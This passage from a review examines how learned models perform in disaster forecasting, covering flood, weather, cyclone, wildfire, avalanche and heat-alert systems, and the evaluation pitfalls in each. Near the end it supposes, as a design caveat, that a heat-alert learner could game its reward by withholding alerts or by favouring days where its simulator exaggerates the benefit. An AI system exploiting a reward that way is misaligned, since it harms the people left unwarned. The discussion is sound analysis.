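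The model produces a probability distribution of the flow for each day. To calculate the published scores, the team took the median of that distribution and averaged it over three separately trained copies of the model. The scores therefore measure the accuracy of a single flow value for each day, not whether the model's probabilities are right.

The paper compared Google's model with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood system, which the ECMWF runs. Three of the paper's authors worked at the ECMWF, so Google did not evaluate its model alone. The comparison favoured GloFAS, because its score included some rivers and years that its developers had used to calibrate it, while Google's model was tested only on rivers and years left out of its training.

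Nearing and colleagues scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low. Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of warnings that were followed by a flood, or one minus the false alarm ratio. The river town in the earlier example, with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4, would have an F1 of 0.53. The table shows the share of gauges at which each model had the higher F1 for same-day estimates. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

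| Flood expected once in | Google's model better | Equal | GloFAS better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 1% | 35% |
| 2 years | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| 5 years | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 10 years | 49% | 27% | 24% |

Ties between Google's model and GloFAS become common for ten-year floods, perhaps because a typical gauge has recorded only two or three of them and both models often missed them all. For floods up to the five-year size, Google's forecasts five days ahead were as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates. Four or five extra days of warning may matter more than a higher score to a town that has to move people and livestock.

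The model's scores are modest. Its average F1 for five-year floods ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the south-west Pacific, against 0.15 to 0.32 for GloFAS. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.46 would mean that the model missed more than half of the floods and that more than half of its warnings were false. It is also hard to predict where GloFAS would do better, so an agency on a river without a gauge has little to guide its choice between the two. The team trained a classifier to pick the better model from the features of each river basin, but it wrongly chose Google's at 70 per cent of the gauges where GloFAS was ahead.

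In this test, the learned model kept its advantage in average precision and recall at every flood size, up to floods expected about once in ten years. Up to that size, this is good evidence against critics' fear that a learned model would lose its advantage on floods that were rare in its training data. The test did not cover the once-in-a-century floods that emergency planners worry about.

### Flood forecasts for more rivers and for city streets

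Google's flood service covered more than 80 countries when the paper appeared. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026), a company white paper, puts its coverage at around 150 countries and more than two billion people. These figures don't measure accuracy. Other groups have built similar models. *AIFL* (2026) presents a global river model that its developers first trained on a reconstruction of past weather and then adjusted using ECMWF forecasts. The second step addresses a distribution shift between training and use. In service, a flood model receives forecast rain, which is less accurate than reconstructed rain, so a model trained only on reconstructed rain would rely too heavily on the forecasts. AIFL is deterministic and predicts a single flow for each day.

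River models do not forecast floods that cloudbursts cause far from any river, such as in an underpass. These floods leave no gauge record to train on, so Google compiled a record of them from the news. According to Google's *Groundsource*, the company's language model Gemini extracted 2.6 million floods in more than 150 countries from decades of public reports. Google's slides *DL for Flood Forecasting* (2026) outline the model that the company trained on this data. The model takes the past week's weather, tomorrow's forecast and the characteristics of the region, and gives the probability of a flood there tomorrow, which a warning system can compare with a threshold.

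Its accuracy is harder to judge. Google Research's post *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* says the company measured precision against the same set of news reports. A correct alert counts as a false alarm if no newspaper covered the flood, so Google argues that the true precision is higher, and a manual check of 100 alerts per continent found real floods among the supposed false alarms. Google measured recall against a different list, the floods in an international disaster database. That list probably contains mostly large floods, which should be easier to forecast, so the two scores measure performance on different tasks.

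According to a summary of *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, Google claims that the model performs about as well in much of the developing world as the US National Weather Service does in the United States. The summary puts the American service's recall at 22 per cent and its precision at 44 per cent. If the claim is right, the model misses nearly four in five flash floods, though it could still be an improvement for a city with no warnings. Each forecast covers a square of 20 by 20 km, which is too large for officials to tell which streets to clear.

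The training data are a further weakness. *Google turns news reports into data with Gemini to predict flash floods*, in the newsletter alphasignalai, reports that manual reviewers found 18 per cent of the extracted floods unusable. News coverage is also uneven, and Google limits the model to areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre because reports are denser there. A model trained on news reports may underestimate the danger in a poor district whose floods rarely make the news. Google built the data set, the model and the test, so an independent comparison with the call-out records of city fire services would be more convincing.

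### How a learned weather model works

All of these flood models depend on a weather forecast, and learned models have advanced furthest in weather forecasting. A conventional physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in each box, in short steps, on a supercomputer. Developers train a learned model, which contains none of these equations, by giving it the state of the atmosphere at one moment in the past and adjusting its parameters until it can estimate the state six or twelve hours later. They usually use data from 1979 onwards in ERA5, the ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. To forecast ten days ahead, the model runs repeatedly on its own output. Once trained, it is 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model. Most learned models still take their starting conditions from a physics-based system,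 so they have not replaced it.

The first learned models gave a single forecast, and training them to minimize average squared error made that forecast too mild in extreme weather. Suppose tomorrow's highest temperature is equally likely to be 34 or 42 degrees. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 38 degrees, which is certain to be wrong and doesn't show the even chance of dangerous heat.

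An ensemble avoids this, because some of its members would forecast 34 degrees and others 42. If 10 of 50 members pass 40 degrees, the forecast chance is 20 per cent. Google's GenCast produces its members with a diffusion model, the technique that Oishi and colleagues used for tsunami floods. Google's later model, WeatherNext 2, adds random variation inside the network, and Google trained it with a score that measures the whole range of forecasts, not only their average. The ECMWF put its own learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into regular operation in 2025.

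### Cyclone tracks and winds in 2025

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test on hurricanes and typhoons. The team is mostly at the French research institute INRIA and the insurer AXA, rather than at the companies that build the models. They compared the ensembles of GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and the ECMWF's physics-based model on the 53 tropical cyclones of 2025 that reached hurricane strength. For each storm, they scored how much probability an ensemble had placed near the storm's later observed positions.

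Of the 41 storms with enough data to score, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90 per cent, and GenCast did so on 78 per cent. An older version of GenCast had beaten the ensemble on only 68 per cent of an earlier set of storms, from 2021 to 2023. Matias and Brandt, writing for Google, say its three-day cyclone forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

Both learned ensembles put the strongest winds in the right place more often than the physics-based ensemble, but made them too weak for much of the forecast. The physics-based ensemble's winds stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average. The learned ensembles also had calibration errors. An authority may have one plan for a moderate hurricane and another for a severe one, so a forecast with an accurate track but weak winds can lead it to choose the wrong plan. The test included only storms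 that formed, so it did not measure how often the models forecast cyclones that never develop.

Results on tracks are more mixed than the 90 per cent figure suggests. Chalumeau and colleagues point to another benchmark, TCBench, in which the physics-based ensemble of the US agency NOAA beat the learned ensembles tested, though TCBench used different models, seasons and scores. Rare behaviour is also harder to forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, an early learned model from China, on cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather forecast tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

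### A model that had never met a strong cyclone

The models had trained on severe cyclones like those of 2025. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strong storms from the training data to test what happens without such examples. A grey swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

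The researchers used FourCastNet, a learned model that takes fairly little computing power to train, and measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. They trained one version on all the weather from 1979 to 2015. For a second, they deleted every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 or above. This also removed a quarter of the data, so they made a third version with the same amount deleted at random but every strong storm kept. A fourth version left out strong storms only in the western Pacific, and a fifth only in the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, which gave 25 models, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

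The version trained without strong storms failed on the Category 5 storms. When the forecast began a day before a storm reached the strengths removed from training, the model strengthened it at first and then nearly stopped. The pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals, while in the real storms it fell below 970. When the forecast began with the storm already at those strengths, the model weakened it. The version trained with random deletions did about as well as the one trained on all the data, so the loss of data did not cause the failure.

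The version trained without strong storms forecast ordinary weather, weak cyclones and even the tracks of strong cyclones as well as the other versions did. A warning centre that checked it with the usual scores would have approved it, and the model would then have forecast a moderate hurricane when a devastating one was coming.

The versions trained without one ocean's storms did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that ocean would strengthen, many to well below 970 hectopascals, although they were usually less accurate than the full version. They had evidently applied what they learned from strong cyclones in the other ocean. Winter storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, did not help. Sun and colleagues explain that warm, moist air drives a tropical cyclone while temperature contrasts drive a winter storm, so wind and pressure are related differently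 in the two.

The team also tested whether missing physics was the explanation. Around a real cyclone, the wind speed and the slope of the pressure nearly balance. The forecasts broke this balance near the centre whether or not the model had trained on strong storms, so the imbalance cannot account for the difference. A more promising remedy is to simulate extreme storms with a physics-based model and add them to the training data.

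The experiment tested one model on one type of event, and that model is older and simpler than those in the 2025 cyclone test. Sun and colleagues expect other models to share the weakness because they learn in essentially the same way. Repeating the experiment on a newer model would require retraining it from scratch, which few groups outside large companies could afford.

### Record heat, cold and wind

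Record-breaking weather provides a milder version of the same test. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified every point on land where the weather in 2020 broke the 1979–2017 record for the same month. They found about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records. These are far from independent, since one heatwave breaks records at many neighbouring points. The team compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast.

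Over the whole year, most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES was better than all three learned models at almost every forecast range, and the same was true in 2018. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. A physics-based model has no such cap because its equations apply equally at 35 and 45 degrees.

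Testing only on records that occurred can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often, just as testing only on earthquakes that caused a tsunami favours a cautious rule. The team therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecasts had exceeded the record, and also compared precision and recall. HRES still performed better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, accept these numbers but dispute the explanation. The learned models in the test each gave an average over possible outcomes, like the 38 degrees in the example above, while HRES gives one possible outcome. An average nearly always falls short of a record. The best evidence for this is the ECMWF's own ensemble. Its members use the same physics as HRES, yet their average had a much larger error on records than HRES did, so a larger error does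 not show that a model lacks the physics.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had adjusted on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. This version still did worse than HRES on that year's record-breaking weather, which suggests that a lack of such weather in the training data is not the only problem.

Wessel and colleagues then scored the ensembles of WeatherNext 2 and GenCast against the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since most weather services correct their forecasts before using them.

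| Record heat in 2022 | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | Physics-based, corrected | Physics-based, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in probability score, three days ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records hotter than every member of the ensemble | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |
| Records observed for each one forecast | 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

The last row shows calibration, where 1 is ideal. For every 100 records that the raw physics-based probabilities implied, 148 occurred. If the shortfall were the same at every probability, an authority that meant to act at a 5 per cent chance would have acted only when the true chance was about 7 per cent. After correction, the probabilities implied too many records. Both learned ensembles were close to 1. In London in July 2022, the temperature exceeded every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, even 12 hours ahead, while the learned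 ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

These results depend partly on which data the forecasts are scored against. The main comparison used the ECMWF's operational analysis, which had also been used to adjust the learned models. It contains about 796,000 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 623,000, but only 317,000 are in both. When the team scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting records. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more neutral reference, the learned ensembles were again ahead on records, by 7 to 19 per cent. But half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based one. Forecasts fall short of station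 records partly because a station measures one spot, while each forecast value represents a square more than 20 km across.

Even the older single forecasts contain more information about extremes than their raw values show. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converted each model's forecasts into probabilities using the statistical relationship between its past forecasts and the weather that followed. GraphCast and FuXi were then more informative than the physics-based forecast in most settings, including for record-breaking events. A duty officer who compares the raw forecast temperature with a fixed trigger does not benefit from this. The forecast will stay below the trigger on many dangerously hot days, and the officer cannot tell those days from safe ones.

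The newer ensembles have therefore closed the gap that Zhang and colleagues found for heat, and probably reversed it. This does not contradict the experiment with the withheld cyclones, because a temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary on a summer afternoon in Seville, and the training data contain thousands of such examples. Sun and colleagues had removed every comparable storm in the tropics from the training data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a limit of that kind, and they tested only one year and one variable. Rain and wind are harder to forecast because they vary more from place to place. Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too, according to Physics World.

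### Frequent hazards and unfamiliar ones

SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (December 2025), a review by European academies for the European Commission, concludes that AI does best at standardised tasks with plenty of data, which are typical of frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. It finds AI poorly suited to new situations and to those without suitable training data. A small group wrote the review in under six months and chose to set out principles instead of scoring particular systems.

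The evidence on floods and cyclones broadly supports this, but how often a hazard occurs is only a rough guide. Cyclones are frequent, yet a model trained without the strongest ones failed to forecast them. Record heat is by definition new to the place where it happens, yet the recent ensembles forecast it well. Reliability seems to depend on whether the training data include similar events of similar strength somewhere in the world. GraphCast forecast the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, and Zhang and colleagues mention its similarity to past storms in other regions as a possible reason.

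SAPEA also warns that a system that works in one river basin may fail in another. Google's river model worked on rivers outside its training data, but its scores were more than twice as high in some regions as in others, so an agency would still need to check it against some local floods.

### When the stated probability is wrong

Neural networks are often overconfident. For example, they might give a 90 per cent chance to events that happen only 70 per cent of the time. Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, tried to reduce this overconfidence in forecasts for the Mediterranean. Their data covered 25,722 fires from 2006 to 2022, with the weather, vegetation, terrain and human activity around each one. They trained on data up to 2019 and tested on data from 2021 and 2022.

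The team separated two sources of uncertainty. The first is chance, since one of two equally dry hillsides may burn only because someone dropped a cigarette there. They trained the network to estimate this directly. The second is uncertainty in the model itself, which more data could reduce. They estimated it by running many versions of the network with slightly different parameters and measuring how much the predictions differed. As forecasts extended from one to ten days ahead, the first kind of uncertainty grew and the second stayed about the same.

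The best version raised the F1 score for next-day forecasts by 2.3 per cent and cut the calibration error by 2.1 per cent compared with an ordinary network. These gains are small, and a map of where the forecast is uncertain may be more useful, because a fire service could refer those areas to an expert.

Good calibration in such a test does not guarantee it in service. The full data contain about one fire for every two million cases without one, where a case is one square kilometre on one day. A network would learn little from so few fires, so the team gave it two cases without a fire for each one with a fire. The team acknowledges that this is itself a distribution shift. By Bayes' rule, a forecast of 50 per cent in the balanced data corresponds to a real chance of roughly one in a million for that square on that day. The map still ranks places correctly from safer to more dangerous, but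 an authority that compared the raw figure with a 5 per cent threshold would warn almost everywhere all summer, so someone has to convert the probabilities back to real frequencies first.

Disagreement between versions of a network is also an unreliable warning sign for events that none of them has trained on. Sun and colleagues ran five models trained without strong storms from 51 slightly different starting points for Hurricane Lee in 2023. All 255 forecasts showed the storm weakening at first, but it was about to become a Category 5 hurricane. Adding learned models from other developers may help only a little, because Zhang and colleagues found that the three they tested tended to go wrong on the same records, possibly because all three had trained on ERA5. They recommend that weather services keep running physics-based models alongside the learned ones, which gives forecasters a forecast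 that does not depend on the same training data.

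## Tests of learned models that choose the warning level

Even with a perfect forecast of wind or river flow, someone must still choose the alert level, and learned models can propose one. The Swiss avalanche service uses a model, trained on experts' past decisions, that suggests a danger level for the next day. American researchers have trained another model to pick the days for heat alerts. It learned by trying out decisions in a simulation, where fewer hospital admissions earned a better score.

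### Learning the danger level from old bulletins

Snow avalanches are Switzerland's deadliest natural hazard. In winter, the country's snow and avalanche institute (SLF) publishes a bulletin at 5 pm each day that gives every mountain region a danger level from 1 (low) to 5 (very high) for the next 24 hours. The level combines how unstable the snow is, how common the weak spots are and how large the avalanches may be. European services have a look-up table for combining these factors, and *The EAWS matrix, a decision support tool* (2026) describes how it was tested in daily use. The table resembles a tsunami matrix, but its inputs are largely judgements because no instrument measures the stability of a whole region.

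Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven automated predictions of the avalanche danger level for dry-snow conditions*, trained a model to predict the danger level directly from measurements. The measurements come from over 100 automatic weather stations, most of them at heights where avalanches start. A physics-based program called SNOWPACK uses them to simulate the layers of snow on the ground. The model takes 30 quantities from the measurements and the simulation, such as the new snow of the past three days and how deep a skier would sink. To train it, the team matched each day's values since 1997 with the danger level that the avalanche bulletin had given for that region.

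The model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether more than 40 cm of snow has fallen in three days, and ends at a danger level. Training builds each tree from a different random sample of cases, so the trees often give different levels, and the share of trees that give a level serves as its probability. If 60 per cent give level 4 and 40 per cent give level 3, the model outputs level 4 but can also output the average, 3.6.

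This gives forecasters some of the information about uncertainty that a matrix leaves out. However, the 60 per cent estimates how likely level 4 is to be the right label, not how likely an avalanche is. An authority that closes a road when the chance of an avalanche reaches 5 per cent could not use the 60 per cent figure to decide whether to close it.

The model also cannot propose level 5, the most serious warning, so that decision is still made entirely by people. Forecasters had used level 5 in fewer than one case in a thousand, too few to train on, so the team merged it with level 4.

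### Why agreement with forecasters is not accuracy

Old bulletins contain mistakes, and a model trained on them learns those mistakes too. Pérez-Guillén and colleagues therefore trained a second version on about a tenth of the cases, for which other evidence, such as reports from observers in the field, supported the danger level. They corrected the level in about 5 per cent of these cases. They tested both versions on the winters of 2018–19 and 2019–20, which they had kept out of the training data.

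| Version trained on | Agreement with published levels | Agreement with checked levels |
|---|---|---|
| Published bulletins | 74% | 76% |
| Checked levels | 72% | 78% |

Each version beat the other when tested on the kind of label it had learned from. Which version looks better therefore depends on whose judgement is treated as correct, and even the checked levels are judgements.

The human forecasts in the bulletin had a similar score, matching the danger ratings that trained observers gave after a day in the mountains about 76 per cent of the time. When the two differed, the bulletin was usually one level too high. The comparison slightly favours the model, because in this test it used measured weather, while the forecasters had to work from a weather forecast.

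Testing a model by how often it agrees with a bulletin can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose the bulletin is right on 80 days out of 100 and one level too high on the other 20. A model that copied the bulletin would agree with it on all 100 days but be wrong on 20, while a model that was right every day would agree with it on only 80.

The version trained on published bulletins copied the forecasters' tendency to err on the high side. Paté-Cornell describes this problem, in which a system recommends decisions that reflect someone else's attitude to risk. Forecasters chose the other version for live use.

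*Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model* (Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the model's first winter of live use, 2020–21. Over 138 days, the model agreed with the published danger level about 70 per cent of the time. Always proposing level 3, the most common level that winter, would have matched it about 39 per cent of the time. The model did as well with forecast weather as with measured weather. It did worse when the danger came from a persistent weak layer, a fragile layer buried in the old snow that can give way long after the storm that covered it.

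Only one member of the warning team looked at the model's output that winter, and the team did not use it to prepare the bulletin. From the next winter every forecaster could see the output, so Pérez-Guillén and colleagues left the later seasons out of their comparison. Agreement might have risen because forecasters followed the model. Retraining on those later bulletins would make this problem worse, since the model would learn partly from its own earlier proposals.

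### Models and forecasters against real avalanches

A fairer test compares both model and human forecasts with actual avalanches. Techel, Purves and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can model-based avalanche forecasts match the discriminatory skill of human danger-level forecasts?*, using 2,977 natural and 1,223 human-triggered avalanches from the three winters from 2022–23 to 2024–25. They tested the danger-level model and two others, one that estimates how easily a person could trigger an avalanche and one that estimates the chance of a natural avalanche.

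People report avalanches but not slopes where nothing happened, so the team could not count false alarms. They chose 709 points across the Swiss Alps to represent ordinary conditions and calculated an event ratio, the number of avalanches at each danger level divided by the number of combinations of point and day at that level. If level 2 covered 20,000 such combinations and 100 avalanches, and level 3 covered 10,000 combinations and 200 avalanches, the ratios would be 0.005 and 0.02, making an avalanche four times as likely at level 3. The better a forecast separates dangerous places and days from safe ones, the more steeply its ratio rises from level to level.

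The bulletin divides each level from 2 upwards into three sub-levels, while the models give probabilities. To compare the two, the team ranked each model's probabilities and split them into groups in the same proportions as the bulletin's levels and sub-levels. If 36 per cent of the human forecasts were at level 1, for example, the lowest 36 per cent of a model's probabilities went into its bottom group. The table gives the results for natural avalanches.

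| Forecast | Typical rise in the event ratio per step | Rise from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Human bulletin | 2.20 to 2.26 times | 1,206 to 1,274 times |
| Natural-avalanche model | 2.07 times | in between |
| Danger-level model | 2.0 times | 1,163 times |
| Human-triggering model | 1.63 times | 286 times |

The bulletin has a range of scores because each model had data for slightly different days. Its lead was statistically significant over every model except the natural-avalanche model. For avalanches that people triggered, the bulletin's ratio rose by a factor of 1.53 to 1.67 per step, compared with 1.46 and 1.48 for the two models tested. An earlier version of the study, *Forecasting avalanche danger* (2024), had said that models and forecasters performed similarly.

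The forecasters' lead over the models is hard to interpret because the forecasters had seen the models' output before they wrote the bulletin. They also had reports of recent avalanches, which the models did not. The study therefore compares the models alone with forecasters who had the models' help, and cannot show how either would do without the other. It suggests that the forecasters' extra information helped, though not much on average.

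Event ratios also cannot show whether warnings are too cautious or not cautious enough, because they measure only how well a forecast ranks danger. If the SLF renamed every level 2 as level 3, every level 3 as level 4 and so on, the ratios would rise just as steeply. Because the team matched the size of the models' groups to the bulletin's, the models' results also reflect the forecasters' view of how often each level should occur.

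The avalanche records are also incomplete because observers miss many avalanches. Skiers respond to the bulletin, with fewer going into avalanche terrain at level 3 and far fewer at level 4. At the highest level assigned by human forecasters, the ratio for triggered avalanches fell instead of rising. A forecast that kept people off the slopes would therefore look worse in this test. Natural avalanches are better evidence because they occur regardless of how skiers respond to the bulletin.

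Such records could also replace the bulletin as training data. *Data-driven Prediction of Satellite-observed Avalanche Activity from Snowpack Simulations* (2026) predicts avalanches detected by satellite, so its target does not depend on the forecaster's judgement. Satellite records also contain errors, because detection depends on an avalanche's size and on whether its snow is wet or dry, as Techel and colleagues note.

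### How Swiss forecasters use the models

In winter 2023–24, after three years of testing, forecasters began considering the danger-level model's predictions in their discussions to set the danger level, according to Sciena's *AI – Avalanche Intelligence at the SLF*. Frank Techel, one of the forecasters, said that the model's predictions were often good and sometimes clearly wrong, "but even we're wrong sometimes". By February 2025 the team was using three learned models alongside SNOWPACK. Techel told PowderGuide that a service run purely on data and models might not be the goal.

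The models only recommend a warning level. The forecasters meet at 3 pm, two hours before the bulletin comes out, so they have time to question the recommendation. A duty officer in a tsunami centre seldom has time to do this.

Techel and colleagues suggest that a move from mainly human forecasts to machine-made ones may now be appropriate. They expect forecasters to spend more time checking and explaining forecasts, and want people to take over when data fail or conditions are unfamiliar. The average scores support using the models as a second opinion, but they are weaker support for replacing forecasters, because no forecast in the study came from a service that had stopped using human judgement. Several members of the team work for the institute that produces both the bulletin and the models. Switzerland also has an unusually dense network of mountain weather stations.

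### Learning when to issue a heat alert

Copying experts makes less sense when their decisions are inconsistent. In the United States, local National Weather Service offices issue heat alerts using temperature thresholds and a good deal of their own judgment. Offices without their own criteria can use the national default of issuing an alert when the heat index (a measure combining temperature and humidity) reaches 100°F (38°C) in northern states or 105°F (41°C) in southern ones.

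*Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning* (Considine, Nethery and colleagues, 2025) examined heat alerts in 761 counties from 2006 to 2016. About 17 per cent of the alerts fell on days outside the county's hottest tenth, and 74 per cent of the days in the hottest tenth had no alert. A fixed threshold would be more consistent, but it would treat each day separately. If people pay less attention after several alerts in a row, the best decision today depends on last week's alerts and on the heat still to come.

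Reinforcement learning is designed for such sequences of decisions. A program tries actions, receives a score (the reward) for each, and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. It learns without being given the right answer for any particular day. In the heat study, the program went through summers from May to September, one county at a time.

Each morning the model receives a description of the situation, called the state. It includes how hot the day is by local standards, how much hotter it is than the previous three days, the date and whether it is a weekend. It also includes the alerts issued in the past two weeks, whether there was one yesterday and how many alerts are left. The action is to issue an alert or not. The reward is higher when the expected rate of hospital admissions that day is lower.

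The program incurs no penalty for issuing an alert, so without a limit it could issue one every day. Considine and colleagues therefore limited it to the number of alerts that the Weather Service had issued in that county that summer. This makes the comparison fair, because the program can do better only by choosing better days. The limit also means that two equally dangerous days can get different decisions, which cannot happen under the cost-loss rule. For example, a dangerous day in September gets no alert if the program used its last one in August.

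### A simulated summer

The program could not practise on real people, so the team built a simulator. It replays the weather of past summers, which is safe because an alert does not change the temperature. For admissions it needs a model, fitted to the records of Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over:

admission rate = λ × (1 − a × τ)

Here λ is the admission rate without an alert, a is 1 with an alert and 0 without one, and τ is the share of admissions that an alert prevents. If λ is 1 per 10,000 people and τ is 0.1, an alert lowers the rate to 0.9 per 10,000. Both λ and τ vary with the county and the state, and the fitted τ was lower after recent alerts, a sign of alert fatigue.

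The team trained policies for 30 counties that had issued many alerts and tested them on the summers of 2007, 2011 and 2015. At first the policies did worse than the Weather Service because they used up their alerts too early. They did better once the team allowed alerts only on days above a heat threshold chosen for each county. The table scales the results to all 49 million people in Medicare in 2011.

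| How the alert days were chosen | Estimated admissions per summer, compared with the Weather Service |
|---|---|
| Best learned policy, hot days only | 222 fewer |
| Local threshold, until the budget runs out | 143 fewer |
| Hottest days of the summer, known in advance | 113 fewer |
| Random days | 64 more |
| Same learning method, any day | 301 more |
| National default thresholds | 1,388 more |

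The best learned policy issued alerts earlier and in shorter runs than the Weather Service did. Its estimated reduction in admissions was 0.03 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 1,131 fewer admissions to 491 more. The simple local threshold, a deterministic rule, achieved almost two-thirds of that reduction. Another learning method came to behave almost exactly like the threshold.

In a stricter test, Considine and colleagues trained the policy on data from 2006 to 2013 and tested it on the next three summers. The median gain was a sixth as large as before and no longer statistically significant. In 2016 the policy did slightly worse than the Weather Service. The team considers this result too pessimistic, because a service would update its policy at least once a year.

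The best policy assigns a probability to issuing an alert and then draws at random, so two identical days can get different decisions. When the team made it alert only if that probability exceeded one half, it issued far fewer alerts, in some counties none, and lost its advantage. The researchers suggest showing forecasters the probability and letting them decide. But a 30 per cent probability means that the policy would issue an alert 30 per cent of the time in that situation, and does not measure how dangerous the day is.

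### Judging decisions that nobody made

Every figure in the table comes from the simulator, because nobody can observe the hospital admissions that an alert would have prevented. If the learned policy calls for an alert on 12 June and the Weather Service issued none, the records contain only the admissions that occurred without one. A flood forecast, by contrast, can be checked against the measured river level.

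The simulator may have errors that the test would not reveal. Offices issue alerts on hot days, when more people fall ill anyway, so the analysis has to separate the effect of the alert from that of the heat. The effect is hard to detect, and the model accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in admission rates. The model also requires τ to be above zero, so the analysis could not have shown that alerts do nothing or cause harm. The estimate that the best policy prevents 1.4 per cent of admissions compared with no alerts therefore rests partly on an assumption.

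A rough calculation suggests that the simulator overestimates how many admissions alerts prevent. The 30 counties averaged about 13 alerts a summer in the test years, and in the simulator these prevented about 2 admissions per 10,000 people, or 0.16 per alert. A typical day has about 1 admission per 10,000, so each simulated alert prevents roughly 16 per cent of a day's admissions. Yet the study cites earlier research in which a heatwave day raised these admissions by about 10 per cent. An alert should not prevent more admissions than the heat causes, although the figures are averages from different samples.

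The team trained and scored the policies on the same simulator. Training for the highest reward tends to favour alerts on days when the simulator overestimates their benefit, and the scoring then repeats the error. The team reduced this risk by drawing different plausible values for the simulator's parameters in each practice summer. However, they had fitted the simulator to all the years, including the test years, so the test was not fully independent. A trial that randomly chose which borderline days had an alert would give much better evidence, but an authority would have to accept leaving some people without one.

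### When warnings change the data

Effective warnings reduce the harm that gets recorded, which can make dangerous conditions look safer than they are. For example, if a city issued no alerts, its hospitals might admit 20 people on a day at 40°C and 16 at 37°C. If alerts issued only at 40°C cut admissions on those days to 15, a model trained on temperature and admissions alone would rate 37°C as more dangerous and might move the alerts to the cooler days. The simulator avoids this mistake by including the alerts, but its accuracy then depends on estimating their effect correctly.

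Earlier research found more hospital admissions for heat stroke and fluid disorders on days with heat alerts, possibly because the alerts helped people recognise the symptoms and seek help. A program rewarded for reducing those admissions could learn to stop issuing alerts. Considine and colleagues therefore left both conditions out of the reward and counted only less obvious effects of heat, such as blood infections and complications of diabetes.

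The data cover only hospital stays of older people in one part of Medicare, and about 40 per cent of Medicare members are outside that part. The data therefore omit a 35-year-old roofer who collapses at work, as well as anyone who dies at home. If young outdoor workers benefit most from alerts in early summer and older people in August, the program would not take the workers' benefit into account when timing alerts. The researchers suggest that future systems could weigh several kinds of harm and several groups, but someone would have to set the weights.

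Retraining an approved policy also leaves the authority with a policy it has not approved, even if the software keeps the same name. Readers can easily see when a written threshold moves from 38 to 37°C, but retraining can change thousands of parameters at once. Considine and colleagues add that a policy that kept learning in service would probably need to take some random actions to test what works. Some of the alerts the public received, and some days without one, would then be experiments. A service could instead keep each version fixed for a season, run the old and new versions on the same past summers and have staff review every day on which the two disagree.

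### Language models that propose alerts

Researchers have begun to give the same decision to language models. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines these models with reinforcement learning, so that the system jointly learns to choose an action and explain it. One of its tasks is Considine and colleagues' heat-alert problem, which limits the number of alerts and rewards fewer hospital admissions.

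An explanation in words would help if the duty officer could see that it relied on a wrong fact, such as a cool forecast for a day that was already hot, but it would not correct errors in the reward. A language model trained on the same simulator could give a sensible reason for an alert and still favour the days on which the simulator exaggerates the benefit. Its decisions should also have to beat the local threshold that came close to the best learned policy, because any officer can already explain that rule in one sentence.

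## The operating record of automatic earthquake alerts

An earthquake alert is useful only if it arrives within seconds, so software sends it without human approval, whereas Swiss avalanche forecasters have two hours to question a model's proposal before they publish the bulletin. Japan has run a public earthquake alert system since October 2007, and the United States and Google later added their own. Together, these systems have sent alerts for more than two thousand earthquakes, a far larger record than any tsunami centre has.

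### From the first wave to the phone

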